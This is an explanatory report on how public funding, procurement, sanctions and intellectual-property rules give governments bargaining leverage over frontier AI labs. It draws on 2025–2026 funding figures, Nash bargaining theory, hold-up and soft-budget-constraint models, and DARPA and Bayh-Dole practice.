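# Public funding and government leverage over frontier AI labs

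## Who pays for frontier AI, and what government leverage means

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In the United States the leading ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google (maker of Gemini) and xAI (maker of Grok), which Elon Musk folded into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Governments deal with these companies by funding research, buying software, licensing exports and approving data centres, and some officials now talk of governments becoming shareholders. Private investors and customers supply nearly all the money the companies spend. The question of leverage is how much influence governments have over the companies despite paying so little, and whether paying more would increase it.

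Leverage is the ability to obtain terms that the other side would otherwise refuse. A government has leverage over a lab when refusing would harm the lab, for example through a lost sale, a withheld permit or a ban. The amount of leverage depends on what each side can fall back on if the talks fail. A ministry with three other suppliers has a better fallback than one whose staff already do their daily work in one lab's product.

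Underwriting means taking on the risk that a project fails, and only some public spending does this. A grant funds research that may fail, and the recipient normally doesn't have to repay it. A purchase pays for a product or service, and it underwrites only if the government pays in advance or commits to buy something that does not yet exist. Equity gives the government shares, so it gains or loses with the company. A guarantee is a promise to repay a company's lenders if the company cannot, which may cost little at signing and much more later. Supplied inputs are resources the government provides to a lab in kind, such as computing time, data, land or electricity.

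### From public grants to private capital

Governments paid for most AI research in its first three decades. In the 1960s the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, funded the laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon where much of the early work took place, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) also supported university research. British funding shrank after 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill told the country's Science Research Council that the field had not delivered what its researchers had promised. Japan's trade ministry opened its Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982 to build machines that reason in logic. Britain responded a year later with the Alvey Programme, and DARPA with its Strategic Computing Initiative. The Japanese and American programmes both missed their main goals, and the two governments bore the loss without demanding their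 money back.

Funding shifted towards private money in the 2010s. Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI, founded by donors as a non-profit in 2015, took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 because larger models needed more computing than donations could cover. By 2024 private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a note from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a congressional advisory body, had urged the government to double that research budget every year, to $16 billion by 2025 and $32 billion by 2026. Actual spending in 2025 was about a fifth of that year's target.

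The private and public figures measure somewhat different things. Investors' money goes to companies that may spend it on anything from chips to salespeople, whereas the federal figure covers only research, though it defines AI research broadly. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-analysis service, divides the $3.316 billion planned for 2025 into $1.954 billion of "core" and $1.361 billion of "crosscut" funding. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, defines core projects as those with a primary emphasis on AI and crosscut projects as those with their main emphasis elsewhere. At the National Institutes of Health, $808 million of the $1.12 billion AI total was crosscut. A good part of the public budget therefore pays for medicine and other science that uses AI, and contributes little to building better models. However, the federal figure excludes defence research, so the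 true federal total is higher.

The gap is not closing. NSF planned $636 million for AI in fiscal 2024 and requested $655 million for 2026, a rise of about 3% over two years. The administration requested $181.4 billion for all federal research in 2026, about 6% below the estimate for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Scientific American (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that overall research funding would fall again in 2027, but pledged $5 billion for AI in science.

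### The sums side by side

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. In February, Nairametrics had reported a total of $110 billion, with Amazon committing $50 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committing $30 billion each. This was apparently the same round, since the $730 billion valuation reported in February plus the $122 billion raised equals the $852 billion valuation reported in March. OpenAI sought at least $30 billion in its next round but had received about $11 billion by 6 November, and the total might reach $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting.

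Anthropic raised money on the stock market instead. It sold more than 956 million new shares at $83 each on 18 November, and existing shareholders sold over 23 million more and kept those proceeds, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). Seven technology companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the same price, including $10 billion each for Google and Nvidia. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) notes that Google's purchase counts towards a sum it had already promised, so adding the two announcements together would count that money twice.

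The Pentagon's best-known AI contracts are the agreements it signed in 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Actual payments can fall well short of that ceiling. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* gave OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time as $10 billion, so even full payment within a year would have added about 2%.

| Money | Sum | What the sum is | Source |
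|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI round, March 2026 | $122 billion | Private investment at a valuation of $852 billion | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI round, November 2026 | About $11 billion so far, up to $20 billion | Private investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic share sale, November 2026 | $81.3 billion, of which $79.4 billion for the company | Sale to stock-market investors | NPR |
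| Anthropic private placement, November 2026 | $26 billion | Sale to seven technology companies | Observer |
| Pentagon AI contracts, 2025 | Up to $200 million per lab | Purchase ceiling | BusinessWorld, for OpenAI |
| US federal non-defence AI research, fiscal 2025 | About $3.3 billion | One year's spending, for all recipients | CSIS |

OpenAI's March funding round equals about 37 years of federal non-defence AI research spending at the 2025 rate. The four Pentagon contract ceilings total $800 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic raised in November. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and has committed to spending nearly $900 billion more, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). No research agency could finance an important share of that without a budget many times its present size. Public money has a better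 chance of mattering in research that needs small sums and a long wait for results, and that investors pass over because it will probably fail.

The labs' funding is not entirely private, because their shareholders already include companies owned or backed by foreign governments. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, joined SoftBank in OpenAI's November round, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI in February. American public money, for the most part, is not invested in the labs.

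### What governments contribute to revenue

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit, which relays Reuters. The figure comes from Anthropic's Form S-1, the prospectus a company must file before listing its shares in the United States. If it refers to 2025, when revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, government contracts brought in less than $46 million. Sales through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google brought in 47% of that year's revenue, as Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) showed. The government share may be somewhat understated, because income that arrives through a partner need not appear as a government contract. Anthropic has offered its models to intelligence and defence agencies together with Amazon and the software company Palantir, as Quartz's *OpenAI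 just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* mentions.

OpenAI has not published the percentage of its revenue that comes from government. The nearest figure is an unnamed source's estimate that its February 2026 deal with the Pentagon would bring in "just millions of dollars" over 15 months, against projected company revenue of $30 billion for the year. The news site The Information obtained the estimate, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships* relayed it. The estimate comes from one person and covers one contract, but it would have to be far too low for the deal to be a significant share of OpenAI's revenue. Google has no comparable public figure because its parent company, Alphabet, reports its whole cloud business as one segment.

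xAI is the exception, because of who owns it. Government agencies accounted for one-fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of roughly $18.7 billion, or about $3.7 billion, as Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports, and that revenue includes xAI's and the social network X's. The AI segment brought in $3.2 billion by the count of Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026), with no separate figure for its government customers. Most of the government's money presumably pays for rockets and satellites. Even so, an official who wanted something from xAI could raise the matter with a parent company that values its launch contracts. The dependence runs both ways: SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national-security launches of 2025, and the Pentagon could not replace it quickly.

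### Why a small share of revenue does not settle the matter

The government's share of a lab's revenue measures what the lab would lose if the government stopped buying, but a government has other ways to put pressure on a lab. In February 2026, during a dispute over contract terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems. In June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models. The company switched them off for every customer until the department relented, so the order also affected revenue that didn't come from the government. The industry analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate before its next release, for fear of losing billions to a similar order. This is one analyst's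 guess, but the mechanism is plausible.

Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026. If government agencies still account for less than 1% of that, losing all their contracts would cost the company at most about $0.8 billion a year. If an official act drove away 5% of its other sales, a figure chosen only for illustration, the company would lose about $4 billion a year. A buyer that accounts for 1% of a company's sales can therefore do more harm by modestly reducing the other 99% than by cancelling its own orders.

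In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that customers left. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to $16.96 billion, months after the designation. Nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the dispute, but the damage was plainly too small to stop the company's growth. According to PYMNTS, corporate buyers tend to see a government contract as a sign that a supplier is trustworthy, so a contract can also help a lab win other customers, which gives the lab a reason to want it beyond its price.

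Heavy fixed costs make interruptions more dangerous than the revenue share suggests. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* explains that Anthropic must make many of its computing payments regardless of how much capacity it uses, and the company ran an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Such a company can easily give up a small customer but would struggle through a long ban on its main product. Politics can also affect the labs through their investors. Bloomberg reported that investors were less enthusiastic about OpenAI's November round partly because they worried about new obstacles to data-centre construction after the US midterm elections. The effect was not uniform, since less than two weeks later Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it had first proposed.

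When the government accounts for only a small share of a lab's revenue, its threat to take its business elsewhere is weaker. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because so little of its income depended on accepting them. A purchase that is minor for the lab can also be important to the buyer. OpenAI says more than one million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. If their agencies come to rely on it, the government will find it harder to walk away, while OpenAI's position will hardly change. The government may then have less leverage as a customer than it had before it bought anything.

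Much larger investments do not reliably buy control either. The seven companies that put $26 billion into Anthropic received stock that, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), has no vote except where the law requires one. If Google and Nvidia can pay $10 billion each on those terms, a ministry with a few hundred million has to expect something other than votes, or seek control in a form that investors do not use. This raises the question of what public money buys that private money does not. A contract between a government and a lab also needs cloud companies to run the models and employees and contract workers to do the work, so a second question is whose refusal can block a deal.

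## How funding changes a bargain between a government and a lab

What a government gets for its money depends largely on what it and the lab would each have without a deal (their fallbacks). The mathematician John Nash turned this idea into a formula in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He imagined two rational, equally skilful people who both gain by cooperating. He assumed, among other things, that they leave no gain unused and that two people in identical positions get identical results. Each side then receives its fallback plus a share of the surplus, which is the amount by which the deal is worth more than the two fallbacks together.

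*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out Nash's solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. Let V be the value of the deal, g the government's fallback and l the lab's. If the government gets x, the lab gets V − x, and the product is (x − g)(V − x − l). The product is largest when the two gains are equal, so the government gets x = g + (V − g − l)/2, which is its fallback plus half the surplus. This even split holds when the two sides can transfer money freely and neither minds risk more than the other. A side that is more afraid of ending up with nothing gets less.

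### One deal under five sets of conditions

Suppose a ministry wants a lab to put a research team and a block of computing time to work on a public project for a year. The result would be worth 100 to the ministry (in, say, millions of dollars). Without a deal, the ministry would buy another supplier's product, which would be worth 10 to it after paying for it. The lab would earn 70 by using the same people and machines for private customers. The deal is worth 20 more than the two fallbacks combined, and an even split of that gain gives each side 10. The ministry therefore pays the lab 80 and is left with a net benefit of 20.

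The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a lab with plenty of private money does well even if it is no better at negotiating. Only one fallback changes at a time in the table.

| Situation | Government fallback | Lab fallback | Surplus | Government gets | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 10 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Private capital dries up | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| The government sanctions the lab | 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
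| The government has a public alternative | 25 | 70 | 5 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
| The government depends on the lab | 0 | 70 | 30 | 15 | 85 |

With the deal's value fixed at 100, the government gets 50 plus half the difference between its fallback and the lab's. It therefore gains half a point for each point it adds to its own fallback or removes from the lab's. The largest change in the table comes from a shortage of private capital, which no ministry controls. The public alternative raises the government's result by only 7.5, so if it cost more than 7.5 a year to run, it would not pay for itself through better terms alone. It could still be worth having for other reasons, such as security of supply.

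Private customers limit how much the ministry gains from competition between labs. If a second lab offered exactly the same work, the two would undercut each other, but neither would accept less than 70, because both could earn that much from private customers. The ministry would end with 30 instead of 20.

An unconditional grant gives the government even less leverage. Suppose the government gives the lab 20 that the lab keeps whether or not they later agree on the project. The lab's fallback rises to 90, but the total under a deal also rises by 20, so the surplus is still 20 and the government gains nothing in the talks. Public money gives leverage only if the lab would lose it by refusing and could not easily replace it, for example by quickly raising the same sum from investors.

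The price in the example stands for everything that the lab concedes, including inspection rights and limits on how it may sell its models. If the two sides can adjust the price freely, even a weak lab should not end up with a clause from which the ministry gains 3 and the lab loses 8, because both sides would prefer a discount. Where procurement rules or a fixed budget prevent such trades, bargaining strength affects which clauses the contract includes. The total of 100 falls if employees who object to the project resign.

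### Which fallback counts

The formula doesn't specify what "no agreement" means. Binmore and colleagues distinguish three possibilities: one side leaves for good, an outside event ends the talks, or the talks continue without result. A lab may have a different income in each case, so the choice of case can change the formula's result.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models bargaining as a series of offers. One side makes an offer, and the other accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer. Both want to settle, either because they lose something by waiting or because each refusal might end the talks. In both versions, as the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

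This work led to the outside-option principle, under which the chance to leave for good affects the outcome only if leaving would give a side more than its bargained share. Suppose the lab keeps its team idle while it talks to the ministry, and neither side earns anything until they settle or one of them leaves. An even split would give each side 50, but the lab can get 70 by leaving, so the ministry has to give it 70 and keeps 30. The ministry's own option of 10 has no effect, because nobody believes it would give up 30 to take 10. The result is the same if a public alternative raises that option to 25 or dependence reduces it to 0. If a loss of private capital or a sanction cuts the lab's option to 40, each side gets 50, and further harm to the lab gains the ministry nothing.

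Under Nash's formula, any improvement in the government's fallback helps the government a little, but under the outside-option principle, an improvement helps only if it is large enough to make leaving attractive.

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested two predictions with human bargainers. The conventional method puts the outside option into Nash's formula as the fallback. The alternative predicts that the option is irrelevant unless a bargainer would really go elsewhere, and it performed well in comparison. The participants were playing a controlled game with known payoffs, and a ministry negotiating with a company for months may behave differently.

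The outside-option calculation starts from an unrealistic assumption for labs, though, because a lab with private customers still earns its 70 while it negotiates. That income belongs in Nash's formula, much as Binmore and colleagues recommend using what each party receives during a strike when modelling a wage dispute. The government's share also depends on whether it benefits from an alternative during the talks or only after breaking them off. If officials already use a public system every day, the government gets 27.5. If the ministry has only 10 during the talks and could obtain 25 by breaking them off, it gets 25. If breaking them off would bring only 15, it gets 20, as before. A planned public alternative therefore helps the government less in negotiations than one in daily use, and a weak plan doesn't help at all.

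Both methods probably overstate how closely outcomes follow fallbacks. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) gave subjects unequal, randomly drawn fallbacks and told both sides what they were. Subjects responded to their own fallback and to their opponent's only about half as much as Nash's theory predicts. If ministries and labs behaved the same way, a collapse of private capital would raise the government's result in the example by about 12.5 instead of 25.

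*The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) found that subjects responded too little to their fallbacks even when they had earned them rather than got them by luck. In about a quarter of cases, one side's fallback exceeded half of the total, as the lab's does in the base example. A strong lab may therefore take somewhat less than it could, although a company with shareholders and lawyers has more reason than an experimental subject to press its advantage.

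### Patience, threats and uncertainty

Delay can matter more than the option of leaving. In *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, Hall and Milgrom (2008) argue that when a job-seeker and an employer both stand to gain from a deal, each can credibly threaten to hold out but not to walk away. The outcome therefore depends on how much each loses by waiting. A discount rate measures how much less a person values money that arrives a year later. In the alternating-offers model, when the wait between offers is short, each side's share equals the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. A ministry with a rate of 3% facing a lab with a rate of 20% would get 20/23, or about 87%, of what they are dividing.

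Waiting does not always favor the government. The ministry's 3% describes how it values money over years, but an official with a military operation next month or a budget that expires in September is very impatient. A lab with heavy fixed payments and a cancelled share sale would be impatient too. If each round of talks costs each side a fixed sum, the side paying even slightly less per round can take nearly all of the surplus.

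Sanctions work differently from a shortage of private capital, because the government chooses them. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to cover such threats. Each side first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two then bargain from the fallbacks those threats would produce. Since only the difference between the fallbacks affects the split, a threat helps the side that makes it if it would hurt the other side more. In the example, the sanction costs the lab 30. If it also cost the government the 10 it would otherwise have, the government would still get 30, compared with 20 without the threat. The government gains from the threat as long as carrying it out would cost the government less than 30.

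But Nash assumed that threats were binding. If they aren't, the lab may expect officials to back down once talks have failed, because a sanction that costs the government 10 would then bring it nothing in that negotiation. Binmore and colleagues follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting that bargainers can often commit themselves to such threats. A government can respond by imposing the sanction before talks resume, so that the lab already feels its effects, or by accepting a loss with one lab to convince the others that it carries out its threats.

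The models also assume that each side knows the other's valuation, but in practice neither does. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, and the possible valuations overlap, no voluntary procedure can secure every deal that would benefit both. If each thinks the other's valuation could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, even the best procedure completes a sale only when the buyer values the good at least 25 more than the seller does. In the base example, the ministry would pay at most 90 and the lab would accept no less than 70, a gap of 20, so the deal would fail. A public alternative narrows the gap to 5, which improves the government's terms if the two sides agree but makes agreement less likely.

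A third party makes the outcome even harder to predict. Many government purchases of AI need a cloud company's consent as well as the lab's. When three patient bargainers must all agree, the alternating-offers model no longer has a single solution, and Binmore and colleagues give an example in which any division can be stable. The division then depends more on expectations about who will yield, and less on fallbacks, than it does between two parties.

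### Why slow, risky research favours the state

A government has a lasting advantage over most investors because it can wait. For example, a project might cost 60 now and have a 30% chance of producing something worth 300 in ten years, for an expected value of 90. An investor who demands a return of 20% a year would value that at about 15 today, far below the cost. A government that discounts at 3% a year would value it at about 67, and so gain 7 on average by paying for the project.

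The advantage is narrow because the project breaks even at a discount rate of about 4.1%. A government that used 5% would value it at 55 and should also refuse. Economists disagree about whether a low rate is right for public projects. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a government can spread a project's risk over so many taxpayers that it costs each of them almost nothing. A common reply is that governments borrow cheaply because lenders trust them to raise taxes, and that taxpayers still bear the loss when a project fails.

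A stronger argument for public funding is that a company rarely captures the whole value of a discovery. If competitors and users receive half of the 300, a private investor's expected result falls to 45. Even an investor as patient as the government would value that at only about 33 and turn the project down. The government can count benefits to everyone in the country, so it still values the project at 67.

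Private investors have financed frontier AI even though the labs might fail, which is a serious objection to the idea that risky research needs the state. The arithmetic suggests two explanations. If the same project paid off after two years, the investor who demands 20% a year would value it at 62.5 and would fund it despite the 70% chance of failure. If success were worth about 1,240 instead of 300, the same investor would wait the full ten years. Frontier labs partly fit both explanations, since they sell new models within months and their investors hope for a very large payoff.

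Risk alone therefore does not keep private money away. The research left for the state is slow, and its payoff is either modest or something every competitor can copy, which limits the leverage that funding it brings. The state may be the only willing funder, which gives it a strong position on that project, but the net gain is only 7. Under an even split, a lab that declines loses just 3.5 and returns to its commercial work. A university group with no other source of money would lose its whole programme if it declined, so the same grant gives the state far more influence over the group than over the lab.

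### After the money is spent

So far each bargain has happened once, but real relationships last for years, and a contract cannot specify what each side must do in every situation, particularly when nobody knows what next year's models will be able to do. Economists call such contracts incomplete. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and John Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), analyzed their consequences. When something arises that the contract doesn't cover, the parties bargain again. If one side has already made an investment that is useful only in this relationship, the other can demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

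Suppose that, in the base example, the ministry could spend 15 adapting its systems to the lab's model, which would raise the value of the deal from 100 to 120. The two sides together would gain 5. But if they settle the price only after the ministry has spent the money, the surplus is 40, the ministry gets 30 and the lab gets 90. After subtracting the 15 it spent, the ministry has 15, less than the 20 it would have had without adapting. A ministry that foresees this doesn't adapt its systems, so the two sides miss the joint gain of 5.

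A control right, which is the right to decide a matter that the contract leaves open, can solve the problem. Suppose the ministry can have another contractor run the adapted model if talks fail, and that this right raises its fallback to 30. The surplus is then 20, the ministry gets 40 and the lab gets 80. The ministry has 25 left after its spending, so it invests, and the lab does as well as in the base example. The lab loses nothing by granting the right here, because the ministry would not have invested without it.

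A lab has less reason to spend money on improving its models if it expects a government with control rights to decide what happens to them. Grossman, Hart and Moore concluded that control should go to the party whose investment matters more. Labs spend far more on their models than governments do, so by this reasoning a lab should usually keep general control of its technology. A government might still reasonably ask for rights over the parts it paid for or adapted itself.

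Hold-up can also favour the government. Raymond Vernon, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), described how mining and oil companies lost bargaining power to their host countries over time. Before a company invests, the country offers low taxes to attract it. Once the company has dug a mine, which it cannot move, the government raises its demands. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. A data centre is similar because its owner cannot move the building or its power connection. A lab that rents its computing from a cloud company is less exposed, although it may have long payment commitments. Chips age quickly, so the owner of a data centre soon has to decide whether to invest again, and a government that demanded too much the first time may not get another investment.

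When a government buys software, it is often the side that spends money it can't recover. It trains staff, connects databases and rewrites procedures, while the lab can sell the same model to other customers. The government's position then weakens over time, as in the table's case of dependence. Which way a relationship will move depends on which side has spent more on things that would be useless elsewhere.

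Paying in stages gives a funder some protection. Suppose the ten-year research project costs 20 at the start and another 40 after two years, and that a test before the second payment eliminates half of attempts. An attempt that passes has a 60% chance of success, so the overall chance remains 30%, but the government spends the 40 only half the time. At a 3% discount rate, its expected cost falls from 60 to about 39, and its expected gain rises from 7 to about 28. The project also becomes easier to control, because the lab knows the second payment depends on the test.

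However, everyone learns the test result. After a pass, the project has an expected result of 180 with eight years left. An investor who requires a 20% annual return values that at about 42, slightly more than the remaining cost of 40. Private investors will now finance the project, so the government loses much of the leverage it had from threatening to withhold the second payment, even though it carried the early risk that nobody else wanted. If it wants a share of the proceeds or a say in how the lab uses the results, it has to write these terms into the first agreement.

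It is also hard for a funder to stop paying when a project goes badly, and its threat to do so is weaker if people expect it to rescue the project. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this expectation a soft budget constraint. He introduced the term to describe socialist economies, where state firms kept operating at a loss because they expected the state to rescue them. Kornai attributed much of this problem to the paternal relationship between the state and its firms.

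Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) that the problem can arise even if the funder cares only about money. A bad project might cost 40 and then need another 40 before it returns 50. It loses 30 overall, so nobody should start it. But once the first 40 is spent, paying another 40 gains the funder 10, so a rational funder pays. Developers who know this propose bad projects, which the funder cannot tell from good ones at the start. They argued that dispersed lenders can more credibly threaten to stop funding, because the original lender cannot refinance the project alone and a new lender finds the rescue less profitable. But these lenders also tend to turn away good projects that are slow.

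A government can fund long research projects because it is large and patient, but those qualities also make its threat to withdraw less believable. The larger the lab, the less believable the threat, because letting the lab fail would be politically embarrassing and could cut off services that agencies depend on. A commitment to end funding is more credible if the government supports several rival teams, sets the test for continued funding in advance, and gives the decision to someone who did not choose the project.

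### Predictions and how to refute them

These theories are easy to fit to events after the fact. Nobody publishes a lab's fallback, so one can explain any concession by assuming a weak fallback and any refusal by assuming a strong one. A proper test needs outside measures available before the talks end, such as the lab's cash reserves, the number of rival products with security approval, or the share of an agency's staff who use one model every day.

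Nash's formula predicts that governments will get better terms when private funding becomes scarce. Such a shortage is a real possibility, since OpenAI has had difficulty filling its latest round. If several labs went through a long shortage without conceding more to governments, the formula would be a poor guide to this industry. A small increase in concessions would prove little, because the experiments suggest that people respond about half as much as the formula predicts.

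A new public system would help test whether Nash's formula or the outside-option principle better describes these bargains. If a government builds a system clearly worse than the commercial ones and labs immediately offer better terms, that supports Nash's formula. If the offers stay the same until the government is about to switch, that supports the outside-option principle. Contract renewals provide a similar test of the theory of hold-up. Under that theory, agencies that have built their work around one lab should pay more or accept looser conditions than new customers with similar needs. Equal terms for both groups would count against the theory, unless the original contract had fixed the renewal price.

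The bargaining models also predict that a credible sanction will win concessions if it hurts the lab more than the government. A single refusal cannot refute this, because the lab may value the disputed term more than the whole deal or expect a court to lift the sanction. The prediction would be seriously weakened if labs repeatedly took large, lasting losses to avoid terms they had accepted from other customers.

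The argument for state funding of slow research would fail if ordinary investors regularly paid for ten-year projects with modest payoffs that competitors could copy. Large private spending on models that go on sale within a year doesn't contradict that argument. Kornai's theory of the soft budget constraint predicts that recipients will take on worse projects when they expect a rescue, and that public funders will continue projects that a new investor would refuse to start. Records of projects that missed their milestones could show whether this happens. If public agencies stopped such projects as often as private funders did, including the large and politically prominent ones, the soft budget constraint would have little relevance to AI research.

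## Conditions attached to public research money

Richard Nelson made the classic case for public research funding in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), by explaining why a company rarely captures the whole value of its discoveries. Nobody can predict where basic research will lead, and its results are often useful in an industry where the company that paid for them sells nothing. Nelson expected companies with many different products to do more basic research than specialised ones, but still less than society would want. Google's experience fits his argument, since its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

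Kenneth Arrow added in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that information is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. It also costs almost nothing to share, so any price that rewards the discoverer keeps some people from using it. Insurance doesn't solve the problem of risk either, because a researcher fully insured against failure has less reason to succeed. Arrow observed that defence contracts that reimburse a developer's costs act as insurance and weaken this incentive too.

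This argument gives governments a reason to pay for research, but also a reason to make the results free to everyone. A government that does so can't then withhold them from a lab. If it wants leverage, it has to keep some rights or the ability to stop funding, and either can deter the researchers it wants to fund.

### How DARPA picks and stops projects

DARPA spends roughly $4 billion a year through about 100 programme managers, who come from universities and industry and leave after three to five years. To propose a programme, a manager answers questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s. The questions cover what the project is trying to do, how people do it today, what it will cost, and which midterm and final "exams" would show that it works. If the director approves, the manager usually funds several competing teams in phases, each with a measurable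 target. A team that misses its target can lose its money to a rival.

Managers also choose among proposals themselves, whereas the NSF relies heavily on panels of outside scientists. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied the internal records of ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, and found that its managers favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, particularly when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. A panel that averaged its members' scores would tend to reject such proposals.

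DARPA has stopped funding research even after a success. Between 1971 and 1976 it spent about $15 million on speech recognition, and Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the target of a 1,000-word vocabulary. But Harpy processed speech far more slowly than people talk and accepted only rigidly structured sentences, and DARPA declined to fund the five-year continuation the researchers wanted. Managers' short appointments make such decisions easier, because a manager who will soon leave has little to gain from saving a program.

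A funder's threat to withdraw money is much weaker against researchers whom companies want to hire. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross 142 miles of desert, and the best entry covered just over seven. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and Stanford's team won $2 million. Google started its own driverless-car project in 2009 under that team's leader, Sebastian Thrun. DARPA got the faster progress it wanted but had no say over Google's project.

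### What the government keeps

Before 1980, the US government generally owned the patents on university discoveries it funded, and agencies licensed fewer than 5% of them to companies, according to *Despite Trump Cabinet member's claim, taxpayer-funded science pays dividends* (Liotta, 2026). The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities and small businesses keep the patents, and a presidential memorandum extended the policy to large companies in 1983. In exchange, the government receives a "nonexclusive, nontransferable, irrevocable, paid-up license" (Congressional Research Service, *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*), so agencies and contractors working for them can use the invention without paying a royalty.

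March-in rights go further. The agency that funded an invention can order the patent owner to license it to somebody else, and can grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. The agency must first establish one of four things:

- The owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into use.
- The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- They are not meeting federal requirements for public use.
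- They have not kept to the rules on manufacturing in the United States.

No agency has ever used this power, according to *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. Agencies have turned down about a dozen petitions, most of them about the price of drugs and other medical products. One concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient $178,000 a year. The health department refused that petition in 2023, partly because the proceedings would take too long to do much good before the patents expired. Draft guidance from the same year would have let agencies consider price. About 91% of the 51,762 public comments supported it, but all the universities that commented opposed it, and the agencies could not agree. As of December 2025, the guidance had no completion date.

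Several people told GAO that march-in authority is still valuable as leverage. A patent owner who fears an order may license voluntarily, so the lack of orders does not prove that the threat is useless. But the authority applies only to patents from federally funded work. One study that GAO cites found that only 18 of the 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022 were covered solely by such patents. A frontier lab would have even less to fear than most drug companies, since it could be forced to license a patented training method and still keep the model, the data and the know-how secret.

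Rights in software and data therefore matter more for AI than patents do. At the Defense Department, these rights depend mainly on who paid for the development, although the department and the contractor can negotiate different terms.

| Who paid, or what the product is | What the Defense Department may normally do |
|---|---|
| The government alone | Use, change and release it for any purpose |
| The government and the company | Use it freely and give it to other contractors for government work, but not for commercial use; after five years the rights usually become unlimited |
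| The company alone | Use it within the government, under tight restrictions |
| Commercial software | Use it under the licence that ordinary customers get, if this is consistent with federal law |

Shared funding leads to government-purpose rights, which could give an agency leverage because another contractor could take over the software. But a lab that sells the same model to the public will normally sell it to the government as commercial software, under its ordinary licence. The rules were also developed for source code and technical manuals, and it is debatable how they apply to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. An agency that wants the weights should therefore name them in the contract.

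Other transaction agreements are research or prototype contracts exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Congress gave NASA the power to sign them in 1958 and DARPA in 1989, and agencies use them to attract companies that would refuse standard government terms. The Bayh-Dole Act and the usual data clauses do not apply automatically, so the two sides can negotiate ownership, milestones and the right to end the agreement. The Pentagon can also move a successful prototype into production without a second competition if it held one for the prototype. Its 2025 contract with OpenAI was an other transaction agreement.

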